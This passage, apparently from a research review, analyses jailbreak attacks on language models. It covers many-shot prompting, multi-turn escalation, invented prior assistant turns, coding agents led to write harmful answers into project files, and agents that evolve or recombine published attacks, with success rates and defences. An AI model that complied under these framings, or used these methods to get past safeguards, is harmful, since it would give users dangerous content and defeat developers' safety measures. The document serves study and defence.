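Doubling C only means the attacker needs four times as many examples to reach the same probability, whereas halving α makes every further example less useful. But the two defences look equally good in a test with 16 examples, and doubling C looks much better in a test with four.

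### Fine-tuning changes the level but not the slope

Anthropic found that ordinary safety training has the effect described in the middle column of the table. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both raised the level of the curve, so harmful answers became less likely for short prompts, but neither reduced the slope. Anthropic then trained models specifically to give harmless answers to many-shot prompts with up to ten examples. In tests with longer prompts, the level rose again and the slope stayed about the same.

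This helps explain why a short run of examples can stop working while a longer one still succeeds, and it is a reason to distrust tests that use only short prompts. Requiring more examples might be enough to protect a model with a limited context window, but Anthropic notes that attackers can combine many-shot prompting with other jailbreaks, and one such combination needed fewer examples. The researchers tested the specially trained models with only about 30 examples, so the prediction that several hundred would still work assumes that the curve keeps the same shape beyond that range.

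Reducing the slope is difficult because training that stopped a model from learning from examples would also make it less useful. Anthropic found very similar curves for harmless tasks, and the same ability lets a customer show a model a few dozen sorted emails and have it sort the rest. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same kind of curve in the open model Llama 3.1 8B, so the pattern is not limited to Claude.

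Changing the prompt before it reaches the model was more effective in Anthropic's tests. With 205 examples about deception, the attack succeeded 61% of the time. Adding a few examples of refusals before the prompt lowered the rate only to 54%, but adding a written warning before and after the prompt lowered it to 2%. The researchers had not yet tested how such warnings affect ordinary use. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) proposes a related defence that adds one fixed example of safe behaviour and needs no training. The paper treats the harmful examples as a kind of temporary fine-tuning, which the safe example is meant to counteract.

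By 2026, attackers were also using harmless examples. AutoRISE's agent jailbroke o4-mini with them, and a tester in Anthropic's bug bounty programme submitted a jailbreak built on a series of them, which Zhu and colleagues included among their 28. These prompts give the model no harmful answers to imitate, so they may work by establishing a fixed format or simply a habit of answering. A filter that looks for harmful examples would miss them.

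### Attacks spread over several turns

Multi-turn attacks spread a request over a conversation. Crescendo (2024) escalates gradually, relying on the model's tendency to treat each message as a continuation of what came before, which also makes a chatbot useful in long conversations. *M2S* (2025) cites earlier work in which human multi-turn attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that held automated single-message attacks to single-digit success rates.

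TEMPEST, an automated method from 2025, searches a tree of whole conversations and changes its approach according to how the target refuses. Young (2025), in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, ran it on ten models with 100 harmful requests each. Most of the models were open, and none was a closed GPT, Claude or Gemini model. The table shows six of the ten, along with the number of messages the attack needed per success, calculated from Young's totals.

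| Model | Requests broken | Messages sent to the model | Messages per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 115 | 1 |
| Kimi K2 | 97% | 1,269 | 13 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78% | 8,038 | 103 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73% | 7,974 | 109 |
| MiniMax M2 | 55% | 4,260 | 77 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% | 2,804 | 67 |

The results for the weakest models provide almost no evidence about the effect of conversation. Mistral Large 3 usually gave a harmful answer to the first message, which often claimed to be for research or for testing a safety system. These familiar framings still worked on several large models in December 2025.

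TEMPEST's 73% success rate on gpt-oss-120b is far above the average for Fang and colleagues' 30 rebuilt attacks on the same model. But TEMPEST sent about 80 messages for every request and succeeded only about once every 109 messages. The number of attempts could explain much of the difference.

Kimi K2 Thinking, a version of Kimi K2 that reasons before it answers, had the lowest success rate of the ten models, at 42%. More messages might have raised that rate, because the attack sent it far fewer than it sent the gpt-oss models, probably because the search abandons conversations that seem hopeless. Reasoning still made a large difference, since each success took about five times as many messages as on the ordinary Kimi K2.

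These rates are probably somewhat too high. Young used DeepSeek-V3.1 to write the attacks and to judge the answers, and it was also one of the targets. A second judge agreed with its verdicts on 78.8% of 500 sampled conversations. When they disagreed, DeepSeek-V3.1 called the answer harmful more than twice as often as the second judge did.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, tried to separate how much of an attack's success comes from its method and how much from its budget. They broke five multi-turn attacks into parts, such as writing the next message, revising a refused one and deciding when to start again. When they ran the attacks with the same limits on turns and retries, the ranking changed substantially, and some attacks lost much of their advantage. The ranking also depended on the judge. With equal budgets and the same judge, the way an attack writes its messages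 explained most of the remaining variation. Repeated attempts with one fixed plan could do about as well as elaborate methods for inventing new plans.

### Does the conversation itself matter?

A multi-turn attack contains more text, more context and usually more attempts than a single prompt, so a higher success rate doesn't prove that the turns are responsible. *ContextualJailbreak* tested this more directly. Its attacks are invented conversations, including the model's supposed earlier replies, sent all at once. The researchers sent the same material to four open models in three forms. In the table, a nearly complete harmful answer scores at least four out of five, and a complete one scores five.

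| Form of the attack | Nearly complete or complete | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| Final request alone | 37.5% | 9.0% |
| Everything in one message | 73.5% | 29.0% |
| Everything as a conversation | 97.5% | 90.0% |

Turning the single message into a conversation raised the stricter rate by 61 percentage points. The researchers conclude that the attack depends on the conversation's structure as well as its content. A model that appears to have agreed already may be less likely to refuse, because refusing would contradict that agreement.

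However, the experiment favours the conversation, because an automated search developed these attacks as conversations and kept the ones that scored well, with no equivalent search for the best single message. A fair comparison would run a separate search for each form, with the same budget. *MultiBreak* (2026) comes closer by comparing multi-turn attacks with single prompts that another method had optimised for the same harmful goals. It too found the multi-turn attacks more effective.

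The search had probably also improved the wording of the final requests. Sent alone, these requests got nearly complete answers from gpt-oss-120b 48% of the time, although the model had refused every plain request in the same study. The search also did better with more attempts, succeeding on 40% of requests to gpt-oss-120b within 10 attempts and 90% within 100. Crescendo, which does no such search, succeeded on 56%.

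Conversational priming is closely related to many-shot prompting, because in both the attacker invents earlier replies in which the assistant cooperates. It uses a few exchanges that lead up to the request instead of many separate ones. Both attacks are easiest through a programming interface because, as Anthropic notes, ordinary chat products do not let users insert invented replies. A developer could weaken both by letting only the system add the assistant's turns, although an attacker could still write a conversation as text inside one message.

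### Coding agents that refuse in chat

Coding agents raise a further problem because they write to files as well as in a conversation. In *Refused in Chat, Written in Code*, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, with two Claude models and two Gemini models. They gave each of the four models 204 harmful requests in each of four settings, for a total of 816 cases per setting.

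| Setting | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Direct request in chat | 8 of 816 |
| Request read from a data file | 8 of 816 |
| Request as part of one code edit | 8 of 816 |
| Request within a longer software project | 816 of 816 |

In the last setting, the agent worked on a program for testing another model's safety and wrote harmful answers into it as example data. Kumar and Maple supplied the harmful questions but none of the answers. The first harmful answers appeared after about six exchanges. Two experts marked all 816 answers as specific and usable, but since they marked none as failures, their agreement isn't evidence of how well they could tell successes from failures.

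The contrast is very large, and the other settings show that neither putting the request in a file nor asking for a harmful answer as part of a single code edit is enough to explain it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models tested, had resisted most of the conversations replayed in *ContextualJailbreak*. The requests and judges were different, but the model's resistance in conversation clearly did not protect it inside a software project.

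The 816 successes still overstate the independent evidence. Kumar and Maple started a fresh session for each combination of model and setting and added the requests in small batches, so the answers probably come from a small number of long sessions. An agent's first few harmful answers stayed in its context as examples, much as in many-shot prompting, and the later ones may have followed almost automatically.

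The study also doesn't show which part of the project mattered, because the full version simultaneously added more turns, a respectable purpose and a score for the agent to improve. Kumar and Maple suggest that the agent came to treat refusal as a failure to finish its work. That is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

They recommend that developers check the files an agent writes, monitor the whole session and treat appeals to a benchmark score as a possible warning sign. Each of these measures is hard to apply without blocking legitimate research. AutoRISE, for example, depended on a Claude model that did not refuse to write and improve attack programs.

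### New families or old escalation?

An attack family is a group of attacks that rely on the same weakness, and most of these multi-turn attacks belong to existing families. TEMPEST searches efficiently through familiar framings and escalation. Conversational priming is escalation with the earlier steps already filled in, and it relies mainly on the same weakness as many-shot prompting.

The attack on coding agents is harder to classify because it uses a known technique in a new setting. It builds up to the harmful output gradually, as Crescendo does in conversation. The build-up was necessary, since the agents almost always refused when asked for the same kind of output in one step. Kumar and Maple present the attack as a new kind of failure because the harmful text appears in a file and no single message contains the whole attack. Safety training developed for chat seems to carry over poorly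 to coding agents. Their makers may be able to fix this with training on similar projects, but nobody has yet shown that such training would also work for other kinds of project.

### Which attacks depend on abilities that grow

Taught ciphers, long example lists and multi-turn attacks all put context before the harmful request to change how the model handles it. This context may be the rules of a code, a pattern of answers or an apparent history of cooperation. Models are useful largely because they respond to such context, so developers can't simply train them to ignore it. The more successful defences still let the model respond to context but add a check, such as a classifier that reads the whole exchange or reasoning before the answer.

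The link with capability is clearest for ciphers. Stronger models can read harder codes, and they lose less of their ability while doing so. Older evidence suggests a similar link for many-shot prompting. Anthropic found that larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from the examples, so the attack needed fewer of them. Longer context windows also leave room for more examples. But Anthropic compared models of different sizes with similar training, not older models with newer ones.

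Multi-turn attacks show no such trend. Across Young's ten models, the correlation between model size and success rate was −0.12, which is indistinguishable from zero, although with so few models only a strong relationship would have been detectable. Attacks on coding agents need a model that can manage a software project, so they were not possible against the chatbots of 2023. Among models that can do this, Kumar and Maple's results cannot show whether ability matters, because the small Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers just as often as the larger Sonnet 4.6.

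Greater ability can also help a model resist these attacks. A model that easily decodes a message can check the decoded text against its safety rules, as o1 did in OpenAI's example. Reasoning also cut TEMPEST's success on Kimi K2 by more than half. Whether a stronger model is safer therefore depends on whether its developer trained it to use its extra ability to check requests against its safety rules.

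## Experiments that build new attacks from old ones

Both attacks that AutoRISE's agent used against the frontier models had published precedents, and most multi-turn attacks exploit the same weaknesses as older attacks. Several research teams have examined whether new jailbreaks are mostly recombinations of known parts. If they are, developers could prepare for future attacks by training models on those parts.

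### A dictionary of attack techniques

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) proposes that new jailbreaks largely recombine techniques from earlier ones. Its automated pipeline extracted 16,901 "skills" from 32 papers on attacks, published between November 2022 and November 2024. A skill is a single tactic within a jailbreak, such as making a request look like academic work, which two separately published attack methods both do.

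The pipeline then compressed the skills into a dictionary of about 397 basic tactics, called primitives, and a language model wrote a readable description of each. The researchers built the dictionary only from attacks before 15 August 2024 and tested whether combinations of its primitives could reproduce the skills in later attacks.

The compression relies on sparse dictionary learning, a general method for describing many items with a small set of parts. The method represents each item as a list of numbers, x, and looks for parts d₁, d₂ and so on, such that a weighted sum of a few parts comes close to each item:

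x ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

A standard version chooses the parts and weights that minimise the following total over all items:

squared error + λ × sum of the absolute weights

The error term favours accurate reconstruction, and the penalty pushes most weights to zero, so each item uses few parts. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms.

In a made-up example, four numbers describe how much a skill depends on authority, fiction, format and ciphers. The method has learned three parts from older attacks: pure authority (1, 0, 0, 0), pure fiction (0, 1, 0, 0) and pure format (0, 0, 1, 0). A later skill that imitates an official report might be (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0). If λ is very small, the dictionary rebuilds it almost perfectly as 0.8 × authority + 0.6 × format, so it counts as a recombination. A skill that depends mainly on a cipher might be (0.3, 0, 0, 0.9). Its best reconstruction is 0.3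 × authority, which leaves a squared error of 0.81 out of a possible 0.90. An error this large would suggest that the skill is new.

In the real dictionary, reconstructing a skill from a later attack took about five to seven primitives on average. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* also reports how well the chosen primitives explained each unseen skill. This score rose as the dictionary covered more attacks, then levelled off at about 4.3 to 4.4, apparently out of 5. The researchers interpret the plateau as a sign that new attacks contain less and less that is new.

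This evidence is suggestive, but the later attacks span only about three months, and research papers from the same period often build on one another. A language model may also make an unfamiliar technique look less new by describing it in familiar words. A good match is also less surprising than the dictionary's small size suggests, because there are about 80 billion ways to choose five primitives from 397. A stricter test would leave a whole type of attack, such as ciphers, out of the dictionary. If the remaining primitives still appeared to explain ciphers well, a high score would be poor evidence of recombination.

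### Training a model on combinations

The defence built on this idea tests it more directly, because it measures how models behave rather than how well descriptions match. Adversarial Skill Compositional Training (ASCoT) combines primitives, such as a request for program code and an appeal to authority, applies them to harmful requests, and trains a model to resist the results.

Dabas and colleagues found that ASCoT made two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Zephyr 7B, substantially more resistant to unseen attacks, including multi-turn ones, while keeping refusals of harmless requests low. According to *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, an open model trained this way resisted most attack families better than o4-mini did, with a similar rate of unnecessary refusals. The range of primitives in the training data mattered, not just the number of examples, and resisting complicated attacks required training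 on combinations of several primitives.

If the later attacks had relied on unrelated weaknesses, training on older techniques should have helped much less. But the training may also have taught the models to recognise harmful requests however they are disguised. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) makes this alternative more plausible by describing a defence that adjusts selected attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. After training on plain harmful requests alone, the defence rejected 96.44% of attacks on average. Adding hand-written jailbreaks and optimised suffixes to the training data raised this only to 96.58%, and the rate of unnecessary refusals was about 10% in both cases.

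Good results on known attacks can still be misleading. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that every safeguard classifier it tested did worse on new prompts than on public benchmarks, by at least 6.5 percentage points. Some of the classifiers may have been trained on the benchmark prompts.

### Rewriting 47 published attacks

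In *RedDarwin*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) turned 47 published attacks into working programs and let a coding agent, running the model Kimi K3, modify them. The agent could revise one attack, combine two, or devise a new one after studying the existing attacks and their results. It tested each candidate on four models with 50 requests from AdvBench. The system kept a revised or combined attack only if its average success rate beat that of the attack or attacks it came from, while a newly devised attack had to beat related ones in the collection.

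When choosing attacks to combine, the system favours those whose earlier offspring succeeded, even if they do badly themselves. It represents each parent's value by a probability distribution:

Beta(1 + s, 1 + f)

Here s is the sum of the offspring's success rates, and f is the sum of their failure rates. A parent with two offspring that succeeded 90% and 70% of the time has s = 1.6 and f = 0.4, so its estimated value is 2.6 ÷ 4 = 0.65. A parent without offspring starts at 0.5, and this estimate is much less certain. The system draws a random value from each parent's distribution, so parents that have been tested little still have a chance of being chosen.

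Revision improved 44 of the 47 attacks and raised their average success rate from 18.8% to 47.3%. The agent also produced 15 combinations and ten new attacks. The table shows average success rates for each model, calculated from the published results for individual attacks. These averages include candidates that the system later rejected.

| Development model | Original attacks | Revised attacks | Combinations | New attacks |
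|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.9% | 70.7% | 93.3% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 16.9% | 52.9% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14.0% | 52.1% | 86.5% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.3% | 13.4% | 61.9% | 63.8% |

Revision helped much less on GPT-5.6 Luna, the most resistant of the four models. Five of the 47 revised attacks account for about 85% of the improvement there. The success rate of the other 42 rose only from 4.1% to 5.5%, and 18 of the 47 never worked on Luna.

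The agent made the six familiar role-play attacks work again on the three weaker models, but not on Luna, the strongest. After revision, they succeeded between 76% and 81% of the time on the weaker models, while their average success rate on Luna fell from 8.7% to 4.7%. The system's rule for keeping attacks may have contributed, because a large gain on three models could outweigh a loss on Luna.

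The combinations did far better, partly because the system chose strong parents. The stronger parent in each pair averaged about 73% across the four models, and combining added another 10.7 points. But some combinations were much more effective than either parent. In one pair, the first parent had never worked on Luna and the system had already rejected it as a failure, while the second had succeeded 8% of the time. Their combination worked on all 50 requests. The agent also refined the combination in response to Luna's replies, so the result didn't come only from joining two old attacks.

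### Can a failed attack contain a useful mechanism?

Ma and colleagues conclude that an attack's mechanism can remain useful after the attack itself stops working. The combination that succeeded on Luna and the gains from revision both support this. In a separate test, four attacks went through four rounds of revision. Three continued to improve after the first round, although not steadily, while the fourth peaked before the final round.

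It is less clear that the original mechanisms are responsible. Of the 65 attacks the system kept, 35 use the same technique, which hides text and has the target model restore it. When the agent adds this technique to an old attack, the attack may seem to work again even if its original idea contributes little. The revised past-tense attack, for example, still refers to the past, but within a longer exchange that reconstructs a historical case. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that changing the tense is no longer enough by itself. On Luna, the first revision of this attack lowered its success rate from 14% to zero.

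Ma and colleagues did not test the shared techniques with and without each original mechanism, so it is unclear which part matters. Their results support the claims that published attacks are useful starting points for an agent and that some parts of those attacks work better in a new arrangement. They do not establish that most failed attacks contain a mechanism that would still work on a well-protected model.

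How much recombination researchers find also depends on how finely they divide the attacks. Ma and colleagues broke the 65 attacks into 364 mechanisms. Of these, 340 appeared in only one attack, but 53 of the 65 attacks shared at least one mechanism with an attack produced in a different way, for instance by combination instead of revision. Most attacks therefore contained both shared and unique parts. The large number of unique mechanisms seems to contradict *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, in which a similar number of primitives summarised thousands of skills. Whether the unique parts are new ideas or just details, however, is partly a matter of definition.

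### Results on unseen models

Ma and colleagues then stopped changing the attacks and tested the best ones on 50 requests from another benchmark. Three of the seven target models had not been used to develop the attacks. On those three, 11 evolved attacks had an average success rate of 64.6%, compared with 37.5% for the five best originals. The separate averages are much less consistent.

| Unseen model | Five best original attacks | Eleven evolved attacks |
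|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 26.8% | 60.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.0% | 45.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 39.6% | 87.5% |

On Gemini, the evolved attacks were no better than the originals. One had averaged a 96.5% success rate during development but reached only 12% on Gemini, where the best original attack reached 80%. At least some of the evolved attacks must have exploited weaknesses specific to the development models.

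The agent did much better when it could choose among all the attacks and adapt them to each target. With at most ten queries per request, it succeeded on 100% of requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, 92% of those to Claude Sonnet 5 and 80% of those to Gemini 3.8 Flash. On Sol and Sonnet 5, its first query succeeded more often than any of the three rival methods with ten. Ma and colleagues point out that the result on Sol may be partly because it belongs to the same family as Luna.

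A smaller experiment measured how much the collection of attacks helped. The same agent tried 20 requests on Gemini, with ten queries for each. It succeeded on 25% of the requests without any stored attacks, 50% with the 47 originals, and 75% with the full collection, so the originals and the evolved attacks each added five successes. These numbers are small, but they suggest that old attacks are still useful to an attacker who can adapt them. The evolved attacks may have helped on Gemini, despite their unimpressive average, because the agent needed only one suitable attack for each request.

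With 50 requests per test set, a measured rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate between about 67% and 89%. All the development models were smaller or cheaper than their developers' strongest systems. The results on Sol and Sonnet 5 suggest that attacks developed on such models can work on stronger ones, but the tests did not include Anthropic's Fable models.

Relying on a single judge, an earlier version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, is a more serious problem. Two people checked 100 of its verdicts, and one agreed with 95% and the other with 96%. In most of the disagreements, the judge counted an answer as a success and the person did not. The figures imply that the judge wrongly counted as successes about 5% to 9% of the answers that people considered failures.

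Such errors accumulate over repeated attempts. If the judge wrongly flags 5.5% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success among ten harmless answers is about 43%. The real effect is probably much smaller, since plain refusals are easy to judge. The agent also found an average of 2.6 different successful attacks per request, so most successes probably did not depend on one mistaken verdict. The small differences between targets are less reliable than the overall finding that the agent usually succeeded.

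### Improving attacks that use a model's weights

RedDarwin needs only the target's replies, while *Claudini* tests a similar approach on gradient-based attacks, which require access to a model's weights. These attacks calculate how changes to a string of text would affect the probability of a chosen reply, then search for a string that makes that reply likely. Coding agents rewrote the search algorithms in two experiments.

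In one experiment, the agents developed algorithms for jailbreaking GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model for screening content, and the researchers tested them on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the other, the agents developed algorithms for making small open models reply with a chosen piece of random text. The researchers then tried these algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text. An attack succeeded if it made the model print a particular word, so the researchers didn't have to judge whether the output was harmful. They published early results in a conference abstract and updated results in November 2026.

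| Target and version of the results | Best existing methods | Best agent-made method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, first | At most 10% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, updated | Under 50% | 80% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B, first | 56% | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B, updated | 82% | 100% |

In the updated comparison, where the best existing method had automatically tuned settings, the agents' advantage on SecAlign fell from 44 percentage points to 18. In the random-text task, tuning alone reduced one published method's error from 3.78 to 1.70, where a lower error means the chosen reply is more likely. Part of the agents' original advantage on SecAlign therefore probably came from comparing their carefully tuned algorithms with untuned ones. On the safeguard model, both rates rose and the gap remained at about 30 points or more.

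On the same task, Claude Opus 4.6 reached an error of 0.12 with the library of published methods. Without the library, its error was 2.12, worse than the 1.70 reached by automatically tuning an existing method.

The agents' records also show how much they relied on earlier ideas. In the random-text run with the library, Claude wrote 124 versions, at least 86 of which changed only the settings. The best version came from merging two variants of a published algorithm and repeatedly adjusting the result. Most of the new ideas were ways to get the search making progress again after it stalled.

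The researchers report no fundamentally new algorithms but regard this as a lower bound on what agents can do. Every trial in their system was a complete attack run, whereas a human researcher can test half-finished ideas and investigate why something fails. An agent with the same freedom might invent more. Recombining and tuning existing methods was still enough to beat every existing method in the comparison.

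### Two systems said to discover new attacks

*Evolve the Method, Not the Prompts* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes EvoSynth, a group of agents that write and revise attack programs, as able to invent entirely new mechanisms. EvoSynth succeeded on 85.5% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 52.5% for the best earlier method.

The evidence that the attacks are new is weaker than the evidence that they work. Chen and colleagues measured how much the prompts differed in meaning and found a median distance of 0.82, compared with 0.63 for a rival system. Like AutoRISE's novelty measure, this distance does not show whether the prompts exploit different weaknesses. The attack they highlight as new combines a story built from interchangeable parts with several layers of encoding and a structured format. All three techniques were already familiar, although the program that combines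 them may be original.

*JailbreakSkill* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) started with 16 known techniques. When attacks failed, an agent refined and combined the techniques and added new ones. The success rate on AdvBench requests to GPT-5.4 rose from 13.9% to 62.5%. The query limit also rose from ten to 30, but the same increase gave four rival methods only about 9 to 16 percentage points, so most of the gain probably came from the new techniques.

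The advantage was much smaller elsewhere. On GPT-5.4 with a different set of requests, JailbreakSkill gained 14.2 points, while one rival gained 14.0 from extra queries alone. On Claude Sonnet 4.6 with AdvBench, it gained 9.5 points, less than any of the four rivals. The evolved techniques also transferred unevenly between models. One succeeded 44.4% of the time on GPT-5.4, where the agent had developed it, but never on GLM 5.2. Another succeeded 46.5% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 58.4% on GLM 5.2.

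Wen and colleagues give one example of a novel strategy, which presents a request as an unfinished document for the model to complete. Their starting collection already included completing code and filling in tables. The new strategy may usefully extend those techniques, but it does not appear to exploit a different weakness.

### What would count as a new attack family?

These studies use different criteria for calling an attack new: unfamiliar wording, a new combination of known techniques, or a weakness that no earlier attack exploited. Only an attack that meets the last criterion starts a new family, because attacks in the same family share a weakness.

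Classification systems separate these kinds of novelty to varying degrees. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) distinguishes between individual techniques, combinations of techniques, and the exact content of a prompt. This is useful because attackers often combine techniques, including when they work by hand. Maple and colleagues classify attacks by how they bypass a model's safeguards during use, with fixed rules for assigning attacks and dividing categories. A different story or programming method alone would therefore not create a new family.

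Many attacks claimed as novel fit into existing categories. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) found 60 categories that each contained at least ten distinct techniques. The category for attacks generated through reinforcement learning contained 56, including 35 that the audit counted as novel. Dividing the largest categories would add detail without filling any empty part of the classification. Even if no new categories appear, new kinds of attack may have appeared, because broad categories can include attacks that work in different ways.

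A convincing test of whether an attack is new would need evidence from model behaviour as well as from labels. Researchers could train a model to resist every known technique, along with many combinations, and then try the proposed attack. If it worked, it would be a candidate for a new family, although the training might have missed that particular combination of known techniques. Researchers would also need to remove parts of the attack to find out which one matters, then check whether training against that part protects the model from other attacks that use it. Measuring the harm and refusal signals inside an open model could help show whether the attack exploits a different weakness.

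None of the experiments described here included that full test. RedDarwin's ten new attacks are plausible candidates because they worked well and the agent wasn't told which earlier attacks to build on, but it could study the existing collection when it wrote them. Several of the ten involve getting the target to work backwards from an outcome or restore missing text, and these ideas also appear in the revised and combined attacks.

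New families of attacks may instead come mainly from changes in what models can do. Many-shot jailbreaking became practical when context windows grew, and hiding harmful output in project files became possible when models began to work as coding agents. In the toy dictionary, each such change adds a number to the description of every attack, so no combination of the old parts can fully reproduce an attack that uses the new capability. A search that starts with published attacks and tests them only in a chat window is unlikely to find such a weakness, even if it tries many combinations.

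## How the attacker's ability limits what it finds

AutoRISE's agent made almost no progress against two frontier models for about 100 cycles, although both turned out to have weaknesses it could exploit. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, because the attacker may not have been able to find the model's weaknesses.

### When the target is more capable than the attacker

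*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov et al., 2025; later presented at ICLR 2026) measures how this limit depends on the attacking model and the target model. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The study covers more than 500 attacker-target pairs, with models from many developers and of many sizes. The attacking models wrote prompts much as human testers do. The study measured capability with MMLU-Pro, an exam that covers many academic subjects.

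More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was the more capable of the two. Panfilov and colleagues derived a formula that predicts success against a given target from this capability gap. A simple curve shows how such a relation can behave. Convert each exam score s, written as a fraction, into log-odds, ln(s ÷ (1 − s)), and let the gap be the attacker's log-odds minus the target's. Then

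success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × gap))

where k sets how steep the curve is. The table uses an invented value, k = 2, and a target that scores 80% on the exam.

| Attacker's exam score | Gap | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.81 | 84% |
| 80% | 0 | 50% |
| 60% | −0.98 | 12% |
| 40% | −1.79 | 3% |

A tester with the weakest attacker would conclude that this target resists nearly everything, and a tester with the strongest would conclude the opposite.

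Exam scores only roughly predict skill at attacking. Attack success correlated especially with scores on the exam's social-science questions, which makes sense if the attacks depend on persuasion. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that developers measure and control how persuasive and manipulative their models are.

Human testers' ability stays about the same while models improve, so if the relation holds, people working by hand will find less and less, even where weaknesses remain. However, when Davies described his team's work with several leading developers in *State of Jailbreaks*, the team had broken the safeguards of every frontier model it tested, though the work had become much harder.

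People can also use a strong model as the attacker. *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (2025) describes persuading frontier models to help with attacks, sometimes against copies of themselves, so that attacker and target are equally capable. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) had four reasoning models try to jailbreak nine widely used models through conversation, and concluded that such attackers make jailbreaking inexpensive and accessible to non-experts.

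### A rival explanation of the decline

The capability gap may also explain why familiar techniques stop working. Role-play may fail on a frontier model because the target has become more capable than the person or model writing the prompts, regardless of what its safety training covered.

The evidence that the attacker's ability matters is stronger than the evidence that the target's capability does. When different attackers face the same target, its safeguards stay constant, so differences in their success reflect the attackers' ability fairly clearly. Comparisons between targets are harder to interpret because more capable models are usually newer and have had more safety training. *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* found little or no benefit from size alone, but larger models gained substantially more from adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacks. Capability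 may therefore protect a model mainly by making its safety training more effective.

The capability gap between attacker and target doesn't fully explain some results in earlier sections. The 30 attacks that Fang and colleagues rebuilt succeeded far less often on gpt-oss-120b than on the more capable GPT-5.1. RedDarwin's agent ran on the open model Kimi K3, which is probably less capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, yet it jailbroke GPT-5.6 Sol on every request it tried once it could draw on a library of known attacks.

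The higher success rate on Fable 5.1 in Franco's study fits this explanation better, since that model faced a newer attacker than Fable 5 did. The gap in ability between attacker and target probably explains some of the failures of attacks that a model writes from scratch, but it explains them less well than differences in safety training do.

### Why refusals teach an attacker so little

An attacker can also improve through reinforcement learning. It writes a batch of prompts, a judge scores the target's answers, and those scores serve as the reward. This works only if some prompts score better than others. A well-protected model refuses nearly every prompt, so nearly every score is zero, a problem known as sparse reward.

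Suppose that one in 100,000 of the attacker's prompts would succeed. The chance that a batch of 256 contains at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^256 ≈ 0.26%

The attacker would go through about 390 batches, on average, before its first success. Until then every score is zero, so the attacker can't tell whether some prompts came much closer to working than others. The chance that a batch contains a success rises quickly as successful prompts become more common.

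| Share of prompts that succeed | Chance of a success in a batch of 256 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.26% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 23% |
| 1 in 100 | 92% |

Judge errors make the problem worse. If the judge wrongly marks one refusal in 1,000 as a success, false successes will outnumber real ones by 100 to one at the lowest success rate in the table, and the attacker will learn to fool the judge. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) reports some cases of this.

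The share of prompts that succeed depends on the attacker as well as the target. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) describes an attacker trained to make another AI agent break its rules. On very difficult tasks unseen in training, its success rate was 67.0%, compared with 1.7% for the baseline. On the tasks it solved, the expected number of attempts before the first success fell from 52.3 to 1.3.

Rare failures still matter to developers because a popular model answers an enormous number of prompts. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri) points out that a behaviour that occurs once in a million answers will seldom show up in testing but will almost certainly appear after release. The forecasts in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) held across up to a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. Such forecasts give developers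 a rough failure rate, which is easier to find than the prompts that cause the failures.

### Proxy rewards and graded targets

One remedy is to reward partial progress. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to mathematics, where a model normally gets no reward unless a long chain of reasoning ends in the right answer. Partial progress is harder to define for jailbreaks because refusals look much alike.

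Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit lab, addressed this with a modified copy of the target that shows the unwanted behaviour more readily. Their proxy reward, the propensity bound, scores the copy's answers and adjusts each score for how likely the original model would be to give that answer. Suppose the original would produce a harmful answer with a probability of one in a billion after one prompt and one in a million after another. In practice it would refuse both times, but the second prompt earns a higher reward, so the attacker can learn from the difference. Pernice and Aranguri also use a less safe variant of the model, but to estimate how often rare failures occur.

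*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the target's difficulty instead of the reward. Training begins with a version of the target that rarely refuses. Once the attacker succeeds reliably, it moves on to a version with somewhat more of the original safety behaviour, and the last stage is the unmodified model. At every stage some prompts succeed and others fail, so the scores stay informative. When the researchers used only a few large steps between versions, all three attackers reached the original model but then made no progress.

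### Where the curriculum did better and where it did worse

Burzyński and colleagues compared the curriculum with the propensity bound and with direct training on the original model. The attacker was a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the targets were Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. The requests concerned weapons, explosives and illegal drugs, and an answer counted as a success only if it met every criterion in a strict rubric.

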